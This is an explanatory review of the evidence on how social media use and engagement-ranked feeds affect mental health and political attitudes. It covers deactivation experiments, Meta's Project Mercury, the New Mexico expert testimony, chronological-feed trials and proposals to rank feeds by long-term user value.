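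*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far. Meta employees worked on it with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. The researchers paid a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the November 2020 US election. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the results show the effect of five extra weeks away.

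After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into one index.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (using the app at least 15 minutes a day) | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in the index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| After correction for testing 61 outcomes | 0.002 | 0.14 |
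| Reduction in time on the app | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Reduction in time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day | no clear change |

These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as mindfulness training improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook.

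The Instagram result is best read as probable but unproven. As the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) stressed, it is not significant after the correction, which the researchers had committed to in advance. But most of the 61 outcomes were political, because the study was mainly about the election, so someone who cared only about mood from the start could reasonably use the uncorrected figure.

The estimated effect was also larger than average for young women. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD (p = 0.002), while the estimates for young men and for older users were less than half as large. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and looking at many subgroups tends to produce a striking result by chance. Chance seems an unlikely explanation here, since multiplying the p-value by ten, for the ten subgroups in the main Instagram analysis, still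 gives only 0.02. The evidence that young women differ from everyone else is weaker (p = 0.062). On Facebook, the effects were larger for people over 35.

In a smaller experiment before the 2018 midterm elections, some of the same researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants' well-being improved by about 0.09 SD. The later paper lists 1,637 participants in that comparison. It also reports an average improvement of 0.11 SD across seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week, with individual results ranging from 0.02 to 0.47. The highest result came from a study of 140 people. Effects reported in small studies are often too large, because journals and researchers prefer to publish large effects over null ones.

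Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the 2020 study completed it, and people who agree to leave an app for money may be those who get the least from using it. Most experiments also come from the United States and Western Europe. Researchers on the *Deactivation Experiment* project at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics plan a worldwide trial, after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

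Studies without random assignment can produce much larger figures. Harvard Gazette's *Social media detox boosts mental health, but nuances stand out* (2025) reports that young adults' symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% and their symptoms of anxiety by 16.1% after a one-week break from social media. But the participants had chosen to take the break, so they presumably expected it to help.

### Project Mercury

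A dispute over Meta's own research also centres on expectations. In a project code-named Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta did not publish the result and ended the project. The public learned of it in November 2025 from a court filing by US school districts suing Meta and other companies. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the filing.

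According to the filing, Meta blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One of its researchers disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared staying silent to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta says it stopped Mercury because the method had failed. Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone said people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left, which "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform". According to Legal Reader, Stone also said that Mercury was a pilot for a larger study, meant to test whether the design could overcome these expectation effects, and that the design could not.

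Stone's objection is serious, and it applies to every deactivation experiment. People know when they have left Facebook, so researchers cannot use a placebo as they would in a drug trial. The 2020 study reduced the problem by having the control group leave for a week as well. Such experiments may still be informative, because some users may believe that Facebook is bad for them because they have noticed that they feel worse after using it. Meta could have tested whether expectations explained the results by asking people beforehand what they expected, then seeing whether those who expected no benefit also improved.

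If Meta thought the method was flawed, it could also have published the result with that warning. But Mercury alone adds little to the scientific case. The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared, so outsiders could not see how large the effects were, and the effect of a week away from Facebook is weak evidence of how Instagram affects teenagers.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

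A natural experiment avoids some of these difficulties. Facebook opened to US colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005, before it admitted the general public. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined these opening dates with surveys of students' mental health. The students did not know they were part of a study of Facebook, so they had no reason to adjust their answers to suit it.

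The method compares changes in mental health at colleges with and without Facebook. Suppose the share of students with poor mental health rose by 3 percentage points at a college that had just gained Facebook, and by 1 point at a college still waiting for it. The 1 point reflects whatever was affecting students everywhere, and the other 2 points are the estimated effect of Facebook. This estimate is valid only if mental health would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both colleges. ParentData, which explains the study for parents, notes that mental health was not already getting worse at the colleges before Facebook arrived. The decline afterwards lasted about as long as the researchers could follow it, five semesters.

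Facebook's arrival worsened the researchers' index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports relative increases of 9% in depression and 12% in generalised anxiety disorder. If 20 in every 100 students had been depressed before, about 22 would have been afterwards. More students also said that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The researchers think the most likely cause is unfavourable comparison with other students.

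The effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges is about 40% larger than that of leaving Facebook in 2020. One possible reason is that a whole college gained Facebook at once, whereas someone who leaves alone still lives among people who use it. But the students were also younger than most participants in the later study, and the product was very different, because Facebook had no news feed in 2004 and 2005.

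### The dispute over correlations

Most research on teenagers only compares those who use social media more with those who use it less. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. In their analysis, digital technology use had a negative association with well-being but accounted for at most 0.4% of its variation. The association was almost as negative for eating potatoes regularly, and more negative for wearing glasses.

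Explaining 0.4% of the variation in well-being corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average would then have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below average, which is close in size to the effect of leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. An effect this small would still matter for public health if the technology caused it and hundreds of millions of people used it, even though the potato comparison makes it sound trivial.

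Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, the psychologists best known for blaming social media for the decline in teenage mental health, objected that the analysis had grouped social media with television and girls with boys. When they and two colleagues reanalysed the same surveys in 2022, they found associations of about 0.11 to 0.24 between social media use and poor mental health among girls. They also criticised the original analysis for adjusting for some factors that social media might affect. If social media causes conflict with parents, for example, and the conflict causes depression, adjusting for conflict hides part of the harm.

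That reply makes the association larger, but it does not establish which way the cause runs. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024, argued that studies following young people over time suggest that mental health problems come first, and that those who have them use social media more or use it differently. Twenge, however, testified in New Mexico that most studies following adolescents over time confirm that social media use leads to depression.

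Orben and Przybylski themselves found signs of harm at particular ages in a 2022 study, written with two colleagues, of more than 17,000 young people in Britain. Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. This fits the idea that an average over all teenagers can miss sensitive periods, but it does not prove that social media caused the lower satisfaction.

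Allcott and colleagues tested how far correlations can be trusted. They compared their experimental results with two kinds of estimate from the same data, one comparing heavier and lighter users and the other following the same users over time. Both methods gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. A correlation, whether weak or strong, is therefore poor evidence of whether social media causes harm.

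Haidt also relies on the timing of the decline. In New Mexico, the share of young people with major depressive episodes more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23, according to data cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. Haidt argues that explanations specific to the United States, such as school shootings, cannot account for similar declines in other countries. Odgers replies that many things changed in those years and that the causes of mental illness are complex. Timing can make a proposed cause more plausible, but too many other trends coincided with the spread of smartphones for it to settle the matter.

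### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of the research disagree, though less than their conclusions suggest. In 2022, Hancock and colleagues combined 226 correlational studies and found no overall association between social media use and well-being. Users had slightly more anxiety and depression but also better social lives, and these differences roughly cancelled out in the overall figure. That figure is therefore of little use to a parent worried about depression.

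In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which did not differ significantly from zero. He concluded that experiments do not support the case against social media. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed very short breaks, during which people may miss their apps, with breaks long enough for withdrawal to pass. In their reanalysis, the longer breaks improved mental health.

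Ferguson's estimate is larger than the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook and reported as a clear effect. The two estimates are compatible. The main difference is that Allcott and colleagues ran a very large experiment, which could distinguish a small effect from zero. Some of the disagreement between the camps is about whether an effect of this size deserves concern.

Newer reviews still disagree. Burnell and colleagues (2025) combined 32 randomised trials of cutting down on social media and found a small improvement in well-being. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) combined ten studies of giving it up and found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction.

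In a December 2023 report, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. It listed gun violence, climate change, poverty and isolation among the other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health. The committee also described how the apps can harm some young people and help others, and it called for better research and for standards on how platforms design their products.

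### Two warnings from the Surgeon General

Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General and the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, took a more cautious view of the same uncertainty. His May 2023 advisory said that "we cannot conclude that social media is sufficiently safe" for children and adolescents. The Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* page also acknowledges gaps in the research. Murthy's view is compatible with that of the National Academies committee, because he was asking for evidence of safety while the committee was asking for evidence of harm.

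The advisory's best-known statistic is that adolescents who spend at least three hours a day on social media face double the risk of mental health problems, as Fortune's *Take action and protect our kids* (2023) reported. It came from a study that followed about 6,600 Americans aged 12 to 15 and accounted for their earlier mental health. This design is better than a comparison at a single moment, but something else, such as their parents' divorce, might lead children both to spend more time online and to become depressed.

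The advisory also warned that platforms' efforts to maximise engagement could encourage excessive use. It listed recommendation algorithms, notifications, autoplay, infinite scroll and like counts as examples, but did not estimate how much each contributes.

A second advisory, the U.S. Surgeon General's *Surgeon General’s Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026), followed on 20 May 2026 and covered screens of every kind. The post of Surgeon General was vacant at the time (The Star, *A vacant surgeon general’s office issues a warning about screen time*, 2026). The advisory states that it is not a formal systematic review, that most of the evidence is observational and that findings are mixed. It argues that the country should act anyway, because children cannot wait for the research to finish.

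This is a reasonable argument for easy precautions, such as keeping phones out of bedrooms at night. But the advisory also recommends that technology companies eliminate recommendation algorithms, along with autoplay, infinite scroll and reward notifications. The findings in its summary of harms concern screen time, social media use, early phone ownership and cyberbullying, and none compares one way of ranking a feed with another. This advice appears under a heading about designing for well-being instead of engagement, which would allow companies to keep a recommendation algorithm but change its goal.

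### The 21% estimate in New Mexico

Most researchers report average effects, but courts and legislators want to know how many children social media has harmed. In New Mexico, Zachary Ward went well beyond his estimate for lost sleep and estimated that 1 in 10 of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Those children made up 21% of all children in the age group with at least one concern. The two figures imply that about half of the age group had a concern, so the definition of a concern must have been broad.

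| Problem | Share Ward attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| At least one mental health concern | 21% |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |

Ward's testimony describes this kind of figure as an attributable fraction, meaning the share of cases that would disappear if nobody had the exposure. It depends on the proportion of people exposed, p, and the relative risk, RR, which is the exposed group's risk divided by everyone else's:

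attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

In a hypothetical group of 200 teenagers, half use social media heavily. If 30 of the 100 heavy users and 20 of the 100 lighter users are depressed, the relative risk is 1.5, and the formula gives 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Counting gives the same answer, because if heavy users had the same risk as lighter users, there would be 40 depressed teenagers instead of 50, which is 20% fewer.

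The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that heavy use caused all 10 extra cases. If those teenagers were already depressed and went online for company, taking away their phones would still leave 50 depressed teenagers, and the true fraction would be zero. If heavy use caused only half of the extra risk, the relative risk would be 1.25 and the fraction about 11%.

Ward again relied on the state's student survey, and also on a review of the medical literature that favoured strong study designs. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court does not give his relative risks, but they cannot simply be the ones it quotes elsewhere from the same survey. In those figures, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 17% more likely than other students to have symptoms of anxiety. Even if every student had used it that often, a relative risk of 1.17 would give an attributable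 fraction of at most 15%, below Ward's 20%. He may have compared heavy users with students who used it very little, or taken higher risks from the literature.

Justin McCrary, an expert for Meta, criticised Ward's analysis, but the court's findings do not set out his objections. Three other experts for the company argued that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. If they are right, the 21% figure would be unsupported even if the calculation contained no errors.

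The experiments provide a rough check on Ward's figure. Suppose that 30% of teenagers have symptoms of depression, that severity follows a bell curve, and that social media shifts the whole curve. Removing 26% of cases would then require an improvement of about 0.24 SD, which is four times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020 and about twice the effect on young women of leaving Instagram. Ward's figure covers every platform, years of use and a younger group, so the effect could well be larger than that of five weeks away from one app, but it would have to be considerably larger than the best experiments have found.

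### Using an app and ranking its feed

Nearly all of this research concerns the use of social media, not how platforms rank what people see. Someone who deactivates Instagram for an experiment loses the ranked feed, but also friends' photographs, like counts, notifications and the temptation to check them. If her mood improves, the experiment cannot show which of these losses caused the improvement.

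Someone who leaves Instagram may still be exposed to engagement ranking. In the 2020 experiment, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. The researchers concluded that the effect of leaving Instagram came mostly from differences between it and those other apps. If engagement ranking does the same harm on all of them, such an experiment would not detect it.

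In the college study, students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived. The site had no news feed to rank at the time, so social media can apparently do harm without engagement optimisation. Ranking could still make social comparison worse by selecting the most enviable photographs from everyone a student knows, but a study of Facebook as it was in 2004 cannot test that.

An app's ranking can also have a larger effect than the small total effect of the app. For example, if contact with friends on Facebook improved people's mood by 0.04 SD and engagement ranking worsened it by 0.10 SD, leaving would improve mood by 0.06 SD, as it did in the experiment. The result would be the same if ranking had no effect and comparison with friends worsened mood by 0.06 SD. A law that changed the default feed could do a lot of good in the first case but none in the second.

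## What happens when a chronological or unpersonalised feed replaces it?

Researchers have switched randomly chosen users of Facebook, Instagram, X, Bluesky and an Indian app to the kind of feed that many laws require. Most of these feeds showed the newest posts first, and one showed posts picked more or less at random.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment ran around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December and left others on the usual ranking, and reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (*Science*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (SPIA, 2023). All were adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds.

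People with chronological feeds used Facebook and Instagram less, and liked, shared and commented less. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users shape themselves, reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram in what appear to be the same experiments. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives a fall of 73%, but this seems to be a mistake. In a companion experiment, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user.

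Some of the saved time went to other apps. Over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent an extra 2.19 hours on TikTok (36% more) and 5.63 hours on YouTube (20% more). Together, that is about five extra minutes a day on apps that also rank by engagement.

The posts they saw on Facebook also changed. In this table, the first three shares come from a blog post by tecunningham (2023), and most of the changes come from Iyer's primer.

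| Content on Facebook | Share of what people saw under the usual ranking | Under the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 14% | Increased |
| Untrustworthy sources | 3% | Up by more than two-thirds |
| Uncivil content | 3% | Down by almost half |
| Sources that share the user's politics | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Sources with opposing politics | 20.7% | 18.7% |

Out of every hundred posts, the chronological feed had about two more from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, and one or two fewer uncivil posts. Untrustworthy sources made up more of the feed because Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. A chronological feed removes that safeguard along with the engagement goal. Even if people saw 20% fewer posts overall, they would have seen about a third more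 from untrustworthy sources.

The results for Instagram are less clear. According to the abstract of the *Science* paper, political and untrustworthy content also increased there, but Iyer describes the changes in untrustworthy and uncivil content as not statistically significant.

Seeing more unreliable news may not change what most people believe. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes another study from the 2020 collaboration, in which removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds did not measurably shift their beliefs. But exposure was rare only "for most users", so an average could hide a larger effect on the few who see a lot of these sources.

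### The emergency changes

Meta changed the comparison feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election. The usual feed may therefore have looked more reliable compared with the chronological one than it would have in an ordinary month.

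The emergency changes may have exaggerated the difference between the two feeds. Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, so for every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an equally long ranked feed had 59. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's number by 24% for the whole study, the ordinary ranked feed would have had about 78. The chronological feed would then have had 29% more untrustworthy posts than the ranked feed, instead of 69% more. The real correction is probably smaller, because the drop began only on 3 November, nearly six weeks into a three-month study. The calculation is also rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of Meta's changes from that of everything else that happened after the election.

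The original researchers replied in a letter that *Science* published with the critique, Courthouse News reported. Their 2023 paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but did not report the emergency changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

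That acknowledgement is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of Facebook's ranking in late 2020, but a weaker one of any general claim that the algorithm protects people from misinformation. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some Facebook employees say the company later withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth.

A two-month experiment described by Northwestern University compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. This allowed the researchers to control the ranking themselves. The experiment involved 2,000 American partisans and took place around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed had about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. It also led people to see their network as more hostile to the other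 party, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

A chronological feed reduced political content on Bluesky but increased it on Facebook. The effect of such a default depends heavily on the ranking it replaces, including any safeguards the company has added.

### Small effects on attitudes

Guess and colleagues had predicted that chronological feeds would reduce polarisation, but they found no significant effect on polarisation, knowledge of the election or voter turnout. The emergency changes are unlikely to explain this, because participants answered the attitude surveys after about six weeks on average, close to election day.

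The 95% confidence interval for the effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, was about ±0.03 SD. tecunningham notes that affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years. The experiment could therefore rule out an effect much larger than one year's average growth, but not a smaller one that builds up over a decade.

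The experiment also changed only the participants' feeds, while their friends went on seeing and sharing what the usual ranking gave them. By tecunningham's rough estimate, the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. In the same post, tecunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation, partly because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed.

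A law would change the feed for far more people than an experiment does. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for everyone. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, though it rises in about a third of the months. Attention also spreads more evenly across the accounts people already follow. But the simulated users can see only prominent accounts they have retweeted before, so the model omits an important factor, which is whom they might discover.

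### Turning the algorithm on and turning it off

Most experiments take engagement ranking away from people who are used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested introducing it to people who had been using a chronological feed. They recruited X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. About 76% had been using the engagement-ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

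| Outcome (effect in SD) | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

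The first four effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant. Turning it off had no statistically significant effects, though the fall in engagement came close (p = 0.08).

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and people newly switched to it began following some of those accounts. By the end, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off did not undo this kind of change, because users kept following the same accounts.

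If that is right, a chronological default would do more for someone opening an account than for someone who has had one for years. A new user would choose which accounts to follow without the algorithm's suggestions, while an existing user would still see posts from accounts the algorithm helped them choose, only with the newest first. An evaluation in the first few months of a law, when nearly everyone is an existing user, could therefore find almost nothing even if the law would eventually have a large effect, and the null result on Facebook has the same weakness.

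But the people for whom the researchers turned the algorithm on were unusual, because they had earlier deliberately chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who like to control their own feed might also react differently to losing that control. In addition, none of these participants was new to X.

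A shift towards conservative opinions is not in itself a harm to the user, and an algorithm with a different slant might have moved people the other way. But if a few weeks of ranking can lead people to follow new political accounts, it might also lead them to follow accounts about extreme dieting, though nobody has tested this. Posts from those accounts would then keep appearing after a switch to a chronological feed.

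### A random feed on an app with few followers

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, the economist Aarushi Kalra studied a TikTok-like Indian platform with almost 200 million users, which she calls "TipTop". Its users hardly follow anyone, so a chronological feed would have shown them little. From February 2023 until the end of the year, the platform stopped personalising the feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users. It showed them random posts in their own language, so each person's feed came to resemble the average user's.

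Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi. She counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective tool gave it a score above 0.2 out of 1, a low threshold that catches some mild posts, and she was most interested in attacks on India's Muslim minority. Over the first month, toxic views fell by 27% and time on the app by 35%, from about 7 hours to 4.5. The averages conceal opposite effects on different people:

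| | Fifth of users with the least toxic feeds beforehand | All users | Fifth with the most toxic feeds beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed in a month, personalised feed | 10 | 19 | 38 |
| Toxic posts viewed in a month, random feed | 13 | 14 | about 19 |
| Change in all posts viewed | No decrease | −14% | −23% |
| Change in toxic posts shared | No increase | −20% | −34% |

Personalisation had been protecting people who avoided toxic posts, and the random feed removed some of that protection. These users saw three more toxic posts a month, which is a small increase, and did not share more of them. For parents, this means that turning off personalisation does not by itself remove toxic posts from a child's feed, because the feed still includes those the platform shows everybody.

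Users who preferred toxic content saw half as much of it, but they were also the most likely to use the app less. In a later survey, they reported spending more time on other platforms, and Kalra did not observe what they saw there. Kalra (2026), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, attributes the overall fall in exposure mainly to these users spending less time on the app. Reduced time can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 figures they viewed 23% fewer posts but 49% fewer toxic ones, so the mix of posts must also have changed.

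When users did see a toxic post, they became 18% more likely to share it, on average. For example, someone who used to share two of the five toxic posts they saw each day might now share one of two. They share half as many, but their sharing rate has risen from 40% to 50%. Kalra concludes that people seek out the posts they like when the algorithm stops supplying them. Users did search more, but posts found that way made up only 0.01% of views, so it seems likelier that they kept sharing the few toxic posts they liked best. After the experiment, their political attitudes did not differ detectably from those of other users.

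Kalra treats the drop in use as a sign that people valued personalisation, which made the posts they liked easier to find. That is probably true for the average user, but people may also have been glad to have some of the 2.5 hours back.

### Abusive posts and frequent posters

Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, used data from November 2021 to study insults, targeted cursing and similar posts that did not break Twitter's rules. Such posts made up a slightly larger share of the posts people saw on chronological timelines than on ranked ones. But people with chronological timelines looked at fewer posts, so they saw fewer abusive ones in total.

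*Bonsai* reports that Twitter's long-term chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day in the same month. At that volume, they would have seen as many abusive posts as the ranked group only if such posts had been 61% more common in their feeds. Abusive posts were only slightly more common, so the chronological group saw fewer of them in total. The chronological feed was therefore better if each insult does a little damage. The rate may matter more than the total if the main danger is that people come to think of abuse as normal, and the ranked feed had a slightly lower rate.

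The lower rate in ranked timelines contrasts with the 2023 audit of the same platform, which found more anger and hostility in the ranked feed. The two studies measured different things, and a post can attack political opponents without being abusive. Twitter also changed owners and altered its ranking between the studies.

Frequent posters can also dominate a newest-first feed. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and five post 40 times. Those five accounts would supply 200 of the day's 295 posts, or about two-thirds of the feed, and the user could easily miss a close friend's only post. In *The Myth of the Algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute asks what neutral baseline an algorithm should be measured against. The question has no obvious answer, because even newest-first order, though easy to understand, favours some accounts over others.

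Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in chronological feeds on X and 11.3% in ranked ones. Part of the difference is probably because news organisations post often, though X's ranking algorithm may also have demoted news for other reasons. A switch to a chronological feed might suit people who use X to follow the news better than those who use it to keep up with friends.

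A new default for the main feed also leaves much of an app unchanged. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) recorded what people saw on X for a week and found that more than half of the posts came from outside the timeline.

### Children and the harms nobody has measured

Adults whose feeds were no longer ranked by engagement generally used the apps less and saw fewer abusive posts in total. But unreliable sources became more common on Facebook, and toxic posts became more common for the Indian users who had previously seen the fewest. None of these experiments tested whether people slept better or found it easier to stop scrolling.

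In the X experiment, turning the algorithm off worsened participants' reported well-being by an estimated 0.01 SD. The published p-value implies a 95% interval from an improvement of about 0.03 SD to a worsening of about 0.05 SD. Even an improvement of 0.03 SD would be only half the benefit that people got from leaving Facebook for five extra weeks in 2020. This is decent evidence that a chronological feed on X does little for the average adult's mood within seven weeks. But the participants were about 50 years old on average, so it is very weak evidence about how a 14-year-old on TikTok would respond.

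The experiments on Facebook and Instagram included only adults, and the Indian study sampled the platform's general user base. None of them measured how often people saw posts about self-harm or eating disorders, the material that most worries parents and coroners. A random feed should break the feedback loop found in the test-account audits, because it does not learn from how long a user lingers on a post. If the Indian result carries over, however, a random feed might show a little of this material to teenagers who would otherwise see none. A chronological feed would break the loop only in part, since teenagers who already follow accounts about self-harm would still see their posts.

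Recent British research on teenagers has focused on limiting their time on social media rather than changing the feed. In *Social media restriction pilots*, a 2026 study commissioned by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), 309 families tried one of three restrictions for a month: 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or no social media apps at all. Participants reported better sleep and well-being, but according to the final report, the study was not designed to establish causal effects.

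A larger trial in Bradford should give better evidence. *UK teens to have social media curfew in world-first mental health study*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes a plan to involve about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from ten schools. Half of the year groups, chosen at random, will have a daily cap and a night-time curfew on social media, and the researchers will compare anxiety and sleep between the two groups. The apps will rank posts as usual for both groups, so the trial can test a default time limit but not a chronological feed.

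## Can a feed be optimised for something better than engagement?

A chronological feed stops optimising for engagement, but it also stops using most of what the platform knows about the user. A platform could instead keep personalising the feed and change the goal. Moehring and colleagues propose long-term user value, which they define as outcomes that match people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". A feed with this goal would act on the party guest's hope that the host will move the crisps, rather than on the urge to keep eating them.

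### Finding out what users value

The most direct evidence of what a user wants is a setting they have chosen, such as a request for fewer diet videos, and Moehring and colleagues rank such controls above every other source. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that few people use them. It summarises a day-long workshop of academics and people from seven platforms, where most of the platforms said that no more than a few per cent of users touch any control beyond following an account.

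Simpler controls do better. Users can dismiss a Facebook post by clicking a small X on it. Facebook trained a model on this kind of feedback to predict which posts a user would dislike. When it used these predictions to rank posts, its survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted to see. The resulting feeds contained over a third less disliked content than the baseline. When participants ranked pairs of posts, the interview-based feed matched their rankings 61% of the time, compared with 51% for preferences they had specified by hand and 48% for the baseline. Random guessing would match 50% of the time, so the interviews helped but still left a lot of disagreement.

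A survey doesn't depend on the user finding a setting. The platform picks a post at random and asks something like "Was this worth your time?" Random selection helps because a small minority of very active people produce most likes and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, but companies that attend a workshop on the subject are probably keener than most. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys for recommendations as "far from pervasive".

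Moehring and colleagues would also let a platform favour actions that take thought or effort, such as bookmarking a post, over quick taps. YouTube did something like this in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention, the tendency of users to keep coming back, later rose. Favouring effort seems the weakest of the accepted routes. Watch time is now a standard target of engagement optimisation, and the group concedes that a long comment may be an impulsive rant. The resulting feed is still ranked by engagement, with adjusted weights, so a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from other engagement-ranked feeds.

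### Predicting the answers nobody gave

Most users never answer a survey about a given post, so platforms predict how they would have answered. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes each step of the process.

They first asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just been shown. The question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and reweighted them to correct for differences between people who replied and people who didn't. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two "unlikely" answers as no, and dropped the neutral ones. They then trained a simple model on these labels to predict a yes from data about the video, the user's history and the platform's existing predictions of engagement.

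The last step changes the ranking. A video gets a fixed bonus if its predicted probability of a yes is above 0.76. If the probability is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall. Anything in between keeps its score. Here are three invented videos, with a bonus of 0.05 and a penalty of half the shortfall:

| Video | Original score | Predicted probability of a yes | Adjustment | Final score |
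|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.46 |

The order reverses, although the original score still makes up most of the total. In a 14-day test of the real system, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. A company has no commercial reason to undo a change that increases use, even by this little.

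The predictions are rough. One platform told the workshop that the correlation between predicted and actual survey answers is typically about 0.2. At that level, a post predicted to score one standard deviation above the mean scores, on average, only a fifth of a standard deviation above it. Such predictions can still improve a feed of hundreds of posts, but they can easily be wrong about any one post.

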